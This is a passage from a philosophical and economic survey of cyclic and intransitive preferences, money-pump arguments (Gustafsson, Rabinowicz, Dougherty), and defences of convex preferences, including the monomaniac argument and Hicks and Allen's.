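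Rachels and Temkin can insist that the reductions stay the same size, so that a finite number of them reaches the itch. On this measure, one step must then fail. If we start with a year at intensity 10, and each step lowers intensity by 0.1 and doubles duration, each pain is worse than the one before until 9.4 for 64 years. The next, 9.3 for 128 years, is slightly less bad. Someone who finds this step as convincing as the earlier ones will not accept the measure. But it is hard to know how much to trust anyone's judgement about 128 years of agony, and later steps involve much longer lifetimes. It seems more reasonable to doubt one of these judgements than the transitivity of "better", though a critic could fairly say that this is the point in dispute.

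Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer concerns preference, not betterness. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to move up and take the money. At setting 1,000 he is in agony and would gladly return all $10 million to go back to 0.

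The coffee drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups. This man would likewise be indifferent between neighbouring settings without the money, but the money makes him strictly prefer the higher one. His preferences therefore form a cycle of 1,001 options and violate acyclicity. Quinn did not think these preferences irrational. He thought that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will prefer to go one setting further when he gets there.

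One reply is that neighbouring settings do differ in how much they hurt. The man might find that 501 feels different from 400 while 500 does not, just as the coffee drinker can tell that cup 60 is sweeter than cup 49 by comparing both with cup 0. The whole increase in pain also outweighs $10 million. If the harm of the whole is the sum of the harms of the 1,000 steps, at least one step must outweigh $10,000, and he is wrong to prefer taking it. Quinn's defenders can deny that the harm of the whole is this sum, or ask which step it is. But such a step could exist even if he cannot identify it, and an agent with acyclic preferences could still be very unsure where to stop.

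### Describing the options

Other apparent cycles depend on what the agent is giving up. Filipović discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing.

These preferences seem reasonable, and we can describe them without a cycle. Staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If we count staying at home as a different option in each case, Maurice's ranking from best to worst is staying at home rather than visiting Rome, visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home rather than mountaineering.

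As with Jack's cycle earlier, the problem is that the same method removes any cycle. A cycle needs an option that the agent prefers in one comparison and ranks lower in another. If we describe every option by what the agent could have had instead, no option appears in two pairwise choices, so requiring acyclicity rules out no pattern of pairwise choices.

Filipović uses Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return, as an example of someone the requirement ought to exclude. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. If "Fiat when Volkswagen is available" counts as a separate option, Herb's preferences don't form a cycle either.

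Broome's remedy is to count options as different only when the difference justifies a preference. In effect, rationality then requires people to be indifferent between options that differ in any other way. Broome holds that a difference justifies a preference only if it affects how good the options are. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home. Fiat shares pay the same whether or not Volkswagen is available, so Herb must be indifferent between his two versions of Fiat, and his preferences are cyclic again.

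Broome accepts that someone must then judge what is worth caring about, and uses this against Humeans who hold that rationality can forbid inconsistent sets of preferences but never a single preference. Filipović shows how hard these judgements can be by describing another version of Maurice, who would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly justifies distinguishing the two options, it is unclear why Herb's hatred does not. If it doesn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him.

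An easier criticism of Herb is that he fails by his own standard, since he wants only the highest return and his hatred of buying Fiat has nothing to do with returns. But this criticism depends on his aim. It would apply equally if his feelings had led him to an orderly ranking that ignored returns, and would no longer apply if he cared about those feelings for their own sake.

James Dreier tried to keep the requirement informative without judging what agents should care about. Since Maurice prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home counts as cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But he can imagine it, and if he would prefer mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive. Filipović objects that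 Herb could have all the imaginary preferences that transitivity requires while his actual choices still formed a cycle.

Mamou proposed that a description should include everything relevant to the agent. Filipović objects, much as before, that the available alternatives are relevant to Herb, so including them would still make his cycle disappear.

Redescription also causes a technical problem for expected utility theory. Leonard Savage's version, which many economists rely on, requires an agent to have preferences between any two acts the theorist can construct, with preferences interpreted as choices. Sugden considers Cathy, who chooses f over g, g over h, and h over f because she expects to regret what she gives up. We could remove the cycle by distinguishing "f when g is available" from "f when h is available". But nobody could offer Cathy a choice between those two, so they cannot be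 acts in Savage's theory. Sugden concludes that transitivity is attractive only if descriptions include everything relevant to the agent, and that Savage's theory can rule out such descriptions.

Filipović would give up redescription of this kind and treat staying at home as the same option whatever Maurice turns down. Maurice's preferences are then cyclic and reasonable, and transitivity is a requirement only in some domains. This keeps the requirement from being empty, but it is no longer universal. Broome keeps the universal rule, but whether anyone has broken it depends on what is worth caring about. In practice the two may disagree little about Maurice or Herb, and the choice between them is largely about whether to make the substantive judgement when deciding where transitivity applies or when deciding what is worth caring about.

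### Choices made at different times

Another way to explain away a cycle is to say that the agent changed its mind. Block and Barnett (2012), in *Transitivity and the Money Pump*, argue that choosing an apple over a banana, then a banana over a carrot, then a carrot over an apple is not irrational, because the choices happen at different times and tastes may change in between. They compare this to Green, who pays $5 to change American dollars into Canadian ones for a trip, cancels the trip, and pays another $5 to change them back. He ends up with his original dollars minus $10, but few people would call him irrational.

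Hudík (2012), in *Transitivity*, replies that Block and Barnett are attacking the wrong assumption. In economic theory, transitivity is a property of preferences at a given time. Choices made at different times show whether preferences are transitive only if we also assume that preferences are stable, and Block and Barnett reject stability. If every apparent cycle is a change of taste, no choices could count against transitivity, so Block and Barnett ought to welcome it as an untestable proposition.

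Hudík seems right about this, and the case of Green supports him. Green first prefers Canadian dollars to American ones and later prefers American to Canadian. If preferences at different times counted together, he would violate the rule that nobody prefers both A to B and B to A, which most writers treat as part of the meaning of "prefer". Nobody thinks Green's case refutes that rule, and a change of taste cannot refute transitivity either. But Block and Barnett are right that a single round of choices is weak evidence of a cycle.

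As for stability, Hudík follows Gary Becker and George Stigler, who held that economists should look for a hidden cause before saying that tastes have changed. If many people cancel trips to Canada at once, they probably did not all change their minds for no reason. Sometimes the hidden cause explains a cycle without a change of aim or a mistake. Veit describes a biological model in which an animal tries to survive the winter by choosing among foraging options with different risks from predators and different chances of success. At intermediate energy reserves, the animal's best survival strategy involves intransitive choices, which make sense as parts of one strategy for repeated decisions with the same aim throughout.

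### Reasoning out of a cycle

If acyclicity is a norm, it would be useful to know whether someone with cyclic preferences can reason her way out of them. Economists usually assume that she can. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, test this assumption using Broome's account of reasoning, in which a person consciously forms a new attitude from ones she already has. Their model treats a person's mind as a set of attitudes, such as beliefs, intentions and preferences. A rule of reasoning adds an attitude to the set if certain others are already in it. No rule removes an attitude or requires that one be absent.

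They prove that reasoning of this kind can achieve transitivity but not acyclicity. Transitivity requires that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you also prefer A to C, so a rule can supply the missing preference. Acyclicity forbids certain combinations of preferences, so someone who violates it has to lose one of them, and no rule can bring that about.

Applying the rule to Maurice's original preferences gives an odd result. He prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so he infers a preference for home over mountaineering, but he still prefers mountaineering to home. If he keeps applying the rule, he ends up preferring each option to every other, and even to itself. He has made his preferences transitive by adding contradictory ones, without removing any cycles.

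Completeness raises a different problem, because a rule that fills a gap in someone's ranking can also create a cycle. For example, if she already prefers B to C and C to A, the rule "always prefer A to B" creates one. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, in general, no set of rules can guarantee completeness without sometimes making consistent attitudes inconsistent.

Maurice could conclude that he ought not to prefer mountaineering to home. On Broome's account, this gives him a new belief but doesn't remove the preference, though the preference may then fade by itself. Dietrich and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen, in which reasoning undermines an attitude and processes outside conscious control remove it. They also acknowledge that the difficulty disappears if reasoning can remove attitudes directly, as some theories of belief revision allow. The result therefore does little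 to show that people can't get rid of cyclic preferences, but it counts against assuming that anyone who thinks carefully enough will end up with acyclic ones.

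## Whether cyclic preferences lead to certain loss

Even if cyclic preferences are possible and intelligible, people who have them may lose money as a result. Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave the first example of a money pump in 1955. In their example, Mr S is choosing among three university posts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank is worth $500 to him. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because $1,000 is too much to give up for the higher rank.

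Suppose that Mr S is an assistant professor. He pays the head of department $25 to become an associate professor, and then another $25 to become a full professor. But he would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, so he pays $25 more to return to his original post. He is back where he started with $75 less, and the head can repeat the cycle until Mr S runs out of money.

Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, reads this story as illustrating an inconsistency that Davidson and his co-authors thought Mr S had whether or not anyone took his money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such stories as arguments. He tries to show that an otherwise rational agent with cyclic preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance every offer it would get. This knowledge matters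 because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do.

### Seeing the later offers coming

If Mr S knows about all three trades in advance, he can avoid the loss. Assume that fees of up to $75 don't change any of his preferences among the posts. He can use backward induction, which means working out what he would do at the last trade and reasoning back from there. If he held the full professorship, he would pay to become an assistant professor again. Buying the full professorship would therefore leave him an assistant professor who is $75 poorer, and he would rather stop at associate professor, $25 poorer. So he buys the associate professorship and refuses to trade further, having paid $25 for a post he prefers to his old one.

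The philosopher Frederic Schick made this kind of reply in 1986. Wlodek Rabinowicz answered it with a trader who repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. Refusing once no longer lets the agent keep what it has, and backward induction then leads it to accept all three trades. But Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) notes a weakness in this answer. The agent has to predict that it would choose rationally at the last offer even if it had irrationally refused the first two. After two irrational refusals, it might sensibly conclude that it is prone to making mistakes.

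Dougherty's own version does not rely on backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry in exchange for her vanilla and a little money, chocolate for her strawberry, and vanilla for her chocolate. Each trade gives her a flavour she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts all three, she again has a pint of each flavour, but less money.

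This argument works only if Jones's preference between two flavours stays the same however much ice cream she has. Dougherty admits that it does not apply to someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but become transitive once she has two. The argument also requires that accepting one trade does not cause Jones to accept the others. If refusing the first trade would lead her to refuse the rest, she should compare refusing them all with accepting them all, and refuse.

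### Paying at the start

In 2020, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a simpler answer to Schick, in which the agent pays at once or not at all. Suppose Mr S now holds the full professorship. The head announces the following offers and will stop dealing as soon as Mr S accepts one.

1. Mr S can pay $25 to keep the full professorship.
2. If he refuses, he can swap it for the associate professorship at no charge.
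3. If he refuses again, he can swap it for the assistant professorship at no charge.

If he refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. But he knows he would accept the assistant professorship if the head offered it, because he prefers it to the full professorship. If he refused the associate professorship, he would therefore end up as an assistant professor. He prefers being an associate professor to that, so he would accept the associate professorship. Refusing to pay $25 would therefore make him an associate professor. He prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $25, so he pays to keep a post he already had.

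This version avoids Dougherty's worry about trusting oneself after a mistake, because it requires Mr S to trust his judgement only at points he could reach without one. Suppose he could reach the offer of the assistant professorship without having chosen irrationally. He would then accept it, which would make his refusal of the associate professorship irrational, contrary to what we supposed. So he can't rationally refuse the associate professorship. Now suppose he could rationally reach that offer. He would accept it, which would make his refusal to pay the $25 irrational, again contrary to what we supposed. So the only rational choice is to pay immediately.

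Longer cycles work the same way. The trader first offers to let the agent keep its option for a fee, and then offers the other members of the cycle one at a time, each in exchange for the original. Gustafsson thinks this shows that Quinn's self-torturer is irrational. The man starts with the device off. He can pay a small fee to keep it off, or else hear offers of setting 1,000 with its $10 million, then 999, and so on down to setting 1 with $10,000. He would accept setting 1 rather than leave the device off, setting 2 rather than wait for 1, and so on up to 1,000. But he prefers having the device off to having it at 1,000, so he pays the fee, although he could have kept it off for free.

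### The premises

Gustafsson lists six premises for the argument that rational preferences are acyclic.

- Unidimensional Continuity of Preference: if an agent prefers one option to another, it would still prefer it after paying some small enough price. The price need not be money, as long as the agent cares about it.
- Backward induction: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
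- Decision-Tree Separability: what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen from there, and not on options the agent has already passed up.
- The Principle of Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free by refusing every offer.
- The possibility of the series of offers: nothing about the options prevents a trader from making these offers in this order.
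- The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability: if some preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Because of the last premise, it doesn't matter that few heads of department sell professorships. Gustafsson doesn't claim that people usually lose anything by having cyclic preferences. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes a similar remark by the philosopher David Lewis about bets that guarantee a loss. Lewis thought the trouble with someone who would accept such bets was that she held two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, not that she might meet a crafty bookmaker.

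The offers must also be possible, and this is a real restriction because nobody could offer Maurice every choice between his finely described options. Gustafsson's solution, which is close to Broome's, is to treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and then to look for a cycle among options that someone could offer.

### Adding completeness

An agent without cyclic preferences may still be unable to rank some options. Suppose someone has an apple, cannot rank it against an orange, and still cannot rank them if either one costs her a cent or two. A trader offers to swap her apple for an orange, and then to swap it back for a cent. If she accepts both trades, she ends up with the apple she started with and one cent less. But her preferences don't require her to accept both. She could just as well keep the orange, so the trader can't count on a profit.

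Gustafsson therefore adds a rule of caution. Roughly, an agent should not turn down an option if doing so might leave it with something worse and could not leave it with anything it prefers to that option. He then imagines a trader who makes the following offers to the person with the apple, stopping when she accepts one.

1. She can pay one cent to keep the apple.
2. She can pay two cents to keep the apple.
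3. She can swap the apple for the orange.
4. She can swap the apple for the orange and pay one cent.

At the last offer, she might choose either fruit. So if she refuses the free orange, she risks getting the same orange for a cent, with no chance of anything she prefers to the free orange, and the rule therefore requires her to accept it. This means that when the trader offers to let her keep the apple for two cents, she is choosing between that and a free orange, and again might choose either. So if she refuses to pay one cent at the start, she risks paying two, with no chance of anything she prefers to the apple for one cent, and she therefore pays the cent.

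The rule of caution is the most doubtful part of this argument. Gustafsson derives it from premises including that a series of choices can be irrational only if one of the choices is, or if the agent's beliefs or preferences are. He also holds that whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent actually does later. But suppose she plans to keep the apple, and knows that she will stick to a plan unless she comes to prefer something else. At the last offer she does not prefer the orange, so she can keep the apple without acting against any preference. She can then refuse every offer without paying anything and, as far as she knows, without risking a loss.

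Gustafsson replies that she could depart from the plan without being irrational, since her reason for making it no longer applies. That seems right, but it shows only that she may depart from it. If she has good evidence that she won't, it is hard to see why she should pay a cent to guard against doing so. Mr S has no such defence, because he would have to choose against his preference to keep the full professorship when the head offers him the assistant professorship. The case against gaps in a ranking is therefore weaker than the case against cycles.

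### Adding full transitivity

If preferences must be complete and acyclic, the remaining violations of transitivity all involve indifference. The coffee drinker is an example. She prefers cup 0 to cup 50, which has half a cube more sugar, but is indifferent between cup 25 and either of them. She has no cycle of strict preferences among the cups, but she acquires one as soon as they have prices. Suppose that she would pay two cents to avoid half a cube of sugar, and picks the cheaper cup whenever she can't taste a difference. Then she prefers

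- cup 50 for nothing to cup 25 for one cent,
- cup 25 for one cent to cup 0 for two cents,
- and cup 0 for two cents to cup 50 for nothing.

A trader can now pump the coffee drinker just as the head pumped Mr S. This requires the extra premise that an agent who is indifferent between two options will prefer one if a small cost is added to the other. The premise is very plausible for the coffee drinker, so it is difficult to accept the argument against cycles while exempting her.

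It is less plausible for someone who says she is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, but is still undecided when the trip to Boston costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that her indifference behaves like a gap in her ranking, and that a trader could exploit her just as he could exploit the person with the apple. For people like her, the argument for transitivity depends on the weaker argument about gaps.

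He also offers a way to avoid the premise about small costs. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and considers B at least as good as C, and C at least as good as A. There are three lotteries, and the prize in each depends on which of three events occurs. The first lottery's prizes are A, B and C, in the order of the events. The second's are B, C and A, and the third's are C, A and B. Whichever event occurs, the first lottery's prize is at least as good as the second's, and in one event it is better. The same is true of the second compared with the third, and of the third compared with the first. If the agent prefers a lottery that is never worse and sometimes better, its preferences among the lotteries form a strict cycle. The argument assumes that the agent ranks the prizes in the same way whichever event occurs.

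Both routes also lead to Suzumura consistency, without assuming completeness. But Gustafsson rejects Bossert and Suzumura's claim that this condition is exactly what an agent needs to avoid money pumps, because he thinks traders can also exploit gaps in an agent's preferences.

### Refusing to trade and sticking to a plan

The obvious advice to Mr S is to refuse all three offers and keep the full professorship and his $25. But he would then have to turn down the assistant professorship at the end, when he prefers it and nothing else depends on his choice. Edward McClennen proposed that a rational agent can be resolute, meaning that it carries out a plan it has adopted even if it would otherwise have chosen differently. Quinn likewise advises the self-torturer to choose a stopping point and keep to it.

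Gustafsson asks how Mr S is supposed to do this. If he keeps to the plan while preferring to abandon it, he chooses against his all-things-considered preference. If adopting the plan changes his preferences, as McClennen has suggested it can, he avoids the loss only by giving up his cyclic preferences, which is what the argument says he should do. If adopting the plan makes him unable to accept later offers, he has a way to bind himself in advance, which the original problem did not include.

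David Gauthier argued that an agent has reason to carry out a plan, even against its preference at the time, if it prefers the result to what it would have got by not adopting the plan. Mr S does avoid the fee this way, but he cannot choose this particular plan from his preferences alone. He prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship, so whichever post he plans to accept, he prefers another. He needs some other rule for choosing a plan, such as one that excludes only plans in which he pays the $25.

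Alternatively, Mr S might care about having kept to his plan, or about not having been a victim. He could then prefer the associate professorship to "the full professorship for $25 when I could have had it for nothing". Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about these things for their own sake, because the lost chance to have something for free is a sunk cost and should not affect what Mr S does next. This is the least convincing of his replies, because many people care about keeping their resolutions, and he needs a substantive claim about what is worth caring about to show that they are irrational.

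Arif Ahmed suggested a rule that takes later choices into account but doesn't require the agent to stick to a plan. Where possible, an agent should avoid any option that might lead, through rational later choices, to an outcome it would not have picked from everything available at the start. Mr S would never pick the full professorship for $25 when he could have it for nothing, so he refuses to pay and ends up as an associate professor.

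Gustafsson objects that the earlier proof still makes this refusal irrational, and he also gives a money pump for agents who follow Ahmed's rule. Suppose that a fair lottery gives Mr S one of the three posts. Before the draw, he can pay $25 to have the head leave him alone afterwards. Otherwise, the head will offer him, for $50, the post he prefers to the one he draws. There is always such a post, and he would always pay for it. His choice is therefore between the same lottery with a loss of $25 and with a loss of $50, so he pays the $25. He could have had the lottery for nothing by refusing both offers, but he can't trust himself to do that. Ahmed's rule doesn't help him, because accepting the first offer and declining it both lead to something he would not have picked at the start.

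Piper thinks that Schick and McClennen were explaining how a rational agent keeps cycles out of its choices, not really defending cyclic preferences. In Piper's view, Schick's agent notices the pattern in its past choices and stops, while McClennen's resolves in advance to avoid it. If that is right, the proposals support the norm against cycles as much as they undermine the money-pump argument.

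### Pairs and threes

In 2013, Gustafsson argued that the series of trades was unnecessary. The head could offer Mr S all three posts at once, and whichever he chose, he would prefer another. This is Sen's argument about finite menus, applied to Mr S's case.

Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not determine preferences among three options. Maurice can happily choose Rome when Rome, home and the mountains are all available, because a trip to Rome then seems cultured rather than cowardly. Even an agent that treats C the same way when comparing it with A and with B may see C differently when A and B are both available. It could then choose A from the three without regret, although it prefers C to A when only those two are available. Levy concludes that neither the single choice nor the series of trades shows what is wrong with cyclic preferences.

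This is a good objection to the single-choice version, which assumes that the agent keeps its pairwise preferences when choosing from the larger menu. It has less force against the version in which Mr S pays at the start, because once he has predicted his later choices, he only compares two outcomes at a time. Levy could answer that all three posts were available when the dealing began, and that this might change how Mr S sees any two of them. But then Mr S's choice between two posts depends on what he could have had earlier, which violates Decision-Tree Separability. So the dispute is again about whether to accept that premise.

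### What kind of requirement this supports

Even so, acyclicity is not a truth of logic. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) distinguishes contradictory preference cycles from consistent ones, and gives the rules of rock-paper-scissors as an example of a consistent cycle. Reversing every rule would give a different game, but not a contradiction. Mr S's preferences are not contradictory in this sense either.

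The money pump instead supports a norm, which is only as secure as the argument's premises about sequences of choices. Johanna Thoma argues that two of the ideas behind such arguments need different standards of success. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should always pursue the outcome it currently most prefers among those still open. Criticizing the whole sequence makes sense if the agent should do well by its preferences over the outcomes open at the start. Gustafsson sees no reason not to adopt both standards, since they never conflict for an agent that satisfies expected utility theory. Someone who accepts only one of them can consistently reject his argument. But they must then accept either that it is sometimes fine to pay for what you could have kept, or that it is sometimes rational to choose what you disprefer when nothing else is at stake. Both seem harder to believe than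 that Mr S's preferences are defective.

Another objection is that money-pump arguments would also condemn rational preferences. Suppose a trader offers someone a dollar, then another, and so on forever, but if she never stops accepting, she has to return everything and pay a dollar more. She prefers more money to less, which is hardly irrational, so it seems that she should accept every offer and end up poorer. Gustafsson replies that this can't be what rationality requires. If she knew that she would accept all the later offers, she would see that accepting the first meant losing a dollar, and would refuse it. He only sketches what she should do instead, but the problem comes from the endless series of offers, and the pump for Mr S needs just three.

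### Why convexity is out of reach

A trader cannot pump an agent merely because its preferences aren't convex. Take an agent that ranks bundles of two goods by u = x² + y². It prefers extremes to mixtures: (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have a utility of 4, and (1, 1) has a utility of 2. To bring in money, suppose that the agent ranks each combination of a bundle and m dollars by

v = x² + y² + m.

The agent accepts a trade only if it raises v, so after any series of accepted trades v is higher than at the start. If the agent had its original bundle back and less money, v would be lower than at the start, so no series of accepted trades can lead to that outcome. This also holds if the agent accepts trades that leave v unchanged, because v still never falls.

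For example, suppose a trader tries to exploit the agent's dislike of mixtures. The agent has (2, 0) and will trade it for (1, 1) only if the trader also pays more than $2. The agent will then pay less than $2 to go back to (2, 0), so the trader loses money on every round.

The result also holds for an agent that foresees later offers. At the last of any finite series of offers, the agent can keep what it has, so its choice leaves v at least as high as refusing would. The same holds at each earlier offer, working back to the first, so the agent never does worse than if it had refused them all. Neither proof uses the shape of the indifference curves, so both apply to any agent whose utility function increases with money, whether or not its preferences are convex.

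Purchases at market prices give the same result. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) uses a consumer's recorded purchases to measure how much money a trader could extract from her. In its example with three goods, the consumer spends $11 on the bundle (1, 1, 2) when (1, 2, 1) would have cost $8. At other prices, she spends $9 on (1, 2, 1) when (1, 1, 2) would have cost $7. A trader who bought each bundle at the lower price and sold it to her at the higher one would gain $5.

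Such a gain is possible only if a consumer's purchases violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids purchases that reveal a cycle containing a strict preference. A consumer who always buys the affordable bundle with the highest x² + y² never violates GARP, so a trader cannot exploit her in this way, even though her preference for extremes may be unusual. If she buys one bundle when another would have cost less, the one she buys has higher utility, because she could have afforded the cheaper bundle with a little more of each good. Two bundles cannot each have higher utility than the other, and the same reasoning rules out longer cycles.

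## The argument that a consumer without convex preferences would buy only one good

A trader cannot exploit a consumer merely because her preferences aren't convex, so a defence of convexity has to start somewhere else. One well-known defence starts from what people buy. Nearly everyone spends money on many different goods, and a consumer without convex preferences supposedly would not. She would be a monomaniac, so we can call this the monomaniac argument. Its steps are:

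1. A consumer faces fixed prices and buys the bundle she likes best among those she can afford.
2. More of a good never makes a bundle worse for her.
3. If her preferences are not convex, the best bundle she can afford contains only one good.
4. In fact, people buy many goods.
5. So people's preferences are convex.

A corner choice is one in which a consumer buys none of some good. With two goods, the bundles that use up her income form a straight line on a diagram, called the budget line. If she spends all her income on one good, her bundle is at one end of that line.

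### How a consumer ends up at a corner

Suppose a consumer with the utility function u = x² + y² has $10 to spend on two goods that each cost $1 a unit. The bundle (5, 5) gives her a utility of 50, (6, 4) gives 52, (8, 2) gives 68, and (10, 0) gives 100. Her utility rises as she divides her money more unevenly.

Her marginal rate of substitution is x/y. At (5, 5) she would give up exactly one unit of y for another unit of x, which is also the market rate. This is the worst bundle on the budget line, though with convex preferences the equality of the two rates would make it the best. If she swaps one unit and reaches (6, 4), she would give up 1.5 units of y for the next unit of x, but she still has to give up only one. Each swap makes the next more attractive, so she continues until she has no y left. If she starts by swapping x for y instead, she ends up with no x.

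At equal prices, she is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), but a tiny price change leads her to buy only the cheaper good. If the price of x rises to $1.01, her $10 buys 9.9 units of x, with a utility of 98, so she spends everything on y. If it falls to $0.99, she can buy 10.1 units, with a utility of 102, so she spends everything on x.

A consumer who always ranks a mixture of two bundles below the better of the two will also buy only one good. Every bundle between the ends of the budget line is a mixture of the two ends, so she prefers one of the ends to it. The same is true with more than two goods. If she has $10 to spend on three goods at $1 each, (2, 3, 5) is a mixture of (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), and she must prefer at least one of those to it.

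### The dispute over the textbook corner

Textbooks by Hal Varian, Steven Landsburg and others show this result with indifference curves that bow away from the origin. Aguirre Sotelo and Block (2014), in *Indifference Curve Analysis*, call the result an error. They think the consumer should choose the point where the budget line is tangent to an indifference curve, which in the example is (5, 5).

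Their reason is that too much of a good thing becomes a nuisance. Indifference curves are then closed loops around the bundle the consumer likes best, like contour lines around a hilltop, and she prefers the inner loops. The part of a loop that bows away from the origin is on the far side of the hill, so moving back towards the origin takes her uphill.

Suppose, for instance, that her ideal bundle is (2, 2), and that she likes other bundles less the further they are from it. If she has to spend all $10, (5, 5) is her best choice and the corners are her worst. But at (5, 5) she has more of both goods than she wants. If she could keep some of her money, she would buy (2, 2) and save $6.

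The textbook result assumes that the consumer always wants more. In the earlier *Indifference Curve Analysis*, Block and Aguirre Sotelo (2012) accept that buying only one good is then the best choice, and that this changes only when the goods turn into "bads". They illustrate this with two utility functions whose indifference curves look the same but rank in opposite orders, as those of x² + y² and −(x² + y²) do. This largely settles the matter, because the shape of the curves does not determine the best choice until we know which curves are better, and the monomaniac argument assumes that those farther from the origin are. The later article also accuses Varian of contradicting himself, because he draws indifference curves as closed loops elsewhere in his book, but a textbook can describe consumers with different tastes.

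A better objection applies to Landsburg's caption, which reads in part, "Nonconvex indifference curves always lead to a corner solution." Preferences are nonconvex if the indifference curves bow outward anywhere, and a consumer whose curves bow outward only in some places may still buy both goods. The caption is true of the curves in his diagram because they bow outward along their whole length.

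A decorator mixes blue and yellow paint to make green. She will accept either two parts blue to one part yellow or one part blue to two parts yellow, but the whole room has to be the same shade, and she wants as much green paint as possible. Both colours cost $1 a litre and she has $9. If she buys six litres of one colour and three of the other, she gets nine litres of green. If she buys the average of those two bundles, 4.5 litres of each colour, she gets only 6.75 litres of green and has some paint left over. Her preferences are therefore not convex, yet she buys both colours whatever they cost, because one colour alone makes no green.

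So the third step of the monomaniac argument is false. It would be true if restricted to consumers whose marginal rate of substitution rises everywhere, but then the argument would show only that most people are not such consumers. That is much weaker than showing that most people have convex preferences.

### Hicks and Allen's defence

The economists John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen gave a related argument in the 1930s. They accepted Vilfredo Pareto's view that utility represents only an order, so they needed a replacement for diminishing marginal utility in the theory of demand. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (1934), they proposed the condition that this report calls diminishing marginal substitutability. They described the marginal rate of substitution as "increasing" because they used the inverse ratio.

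They argue that if a consumer buys both goods, her marginal rate of substitution must equal the ratio of the goods' prices, since otherwise she would gain by swapping a little of one for the other. But if the rate rises as she swaps, she is at a point of minimum satisfaction and would gain by swapping more, as the consumer at (5, 5) would. So the rate cannot be rising at any bundle of both goods where she settles.

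In this argument, Hicks and Allen write that the principle must hold at some points, "or we could get no equilibrium at all", but they do not say that the consumer would otherwise buy only one good. This overlooks equilibria at corners, since the consumer with u = x² + y² can settle at (10, 0). The monomaniac argument fills this gap by adding that real consumers are not found at such corners.

Hicks and Allen recognize that their reasoning covers only the points where consumers settle. They call it a "serious assumption" that the principle holds everywhere, but say it seems justified until someone produces important facts against it. They suggest that exceptions would be "blind spots" on the diagram, where no consumer could settle at any prices.

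Hicks (1939), in *Value and Capital*, begins by observing that nearly everyone decides to buy particular quantities of goods, and doesn't hesitate for ever like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. The principle must therefore be true sometimes, but economists need it to be true more generally if they are to work out how people respond to price changes. Earlier economists had defended diminishing marginal utility by appealing to everyday experience, too vaguely to test. Hicks thought he might get away with doing the same for his own principle, but wanted a surer foundation.

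Hicks justified the assumption by the theory's purpose, which is to derive laws of demand. When prices change, a consumer moves from one settled position to another, and her marginal rate of substitution must be diminishing at both. To derive laws of demand from this, Hicks says, "an assumption is necessary", namely that the rate also diminishes everywhere in between. Otherwise, at some prices the consumer could not choose between two ways of spending her income. When blue and yellow paint cost the same, for example, the decorator can settle at (6, 3) or (3, 6) but not at any point between them.

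Hicks rules out such cases because this is the simplest assumption. He concedes that it may be wrong but thinks it fits experience well. With more than two goods, he needs a stronger version, in which the rate diminishes even when the consumer gives up some y and some z together for more x. He calls this "a fairly drastic hypothesis" and doubts that introspection or experience could establish it.

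Hicks therefore treats convexity partly as an empirical hypothesis and partly as a modelling convention. He doesn't claim that a consumer who violates it is irrational. Paul Samuelson thought this defence was circular. He argued that if we cannot learn by introspection how utility behaves, many people will deny that we can learn how ratios of marginal utilities behave. He asked why anyone should believe in convexity, except that it leads to demand functions that seem plausible. This criticism is fair if economists then use convexity to explain why demand has that form. It is less damaging if they use convexity only to summarize their observations, but then those observations have to support it.

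### What mixed purchases leave hidden

Suppose we see someone buy (5, 5) at fixed prices. If this is her best choice, every bundle she prefers to it costs more than she has. Any mixture of those bundles also costs too much, so (5, 5) cannot be a mixture of bundles she prefers to it. Her indifference curve therefore does not bow outward at (5, 5), though it may bow outward elsewhere.

The statistician and economist Harold Hotelling made this point in 1935. He wrote that if indifference curves are wavy, only the parts that bow towards the origin matter, because the others are "essentially unobservable". As prices change, the consumer's choice jumps across any stretch that bows outward. The jump may reveal that the stretch exists, but we can't use it to measure how far the curve bows outward there.

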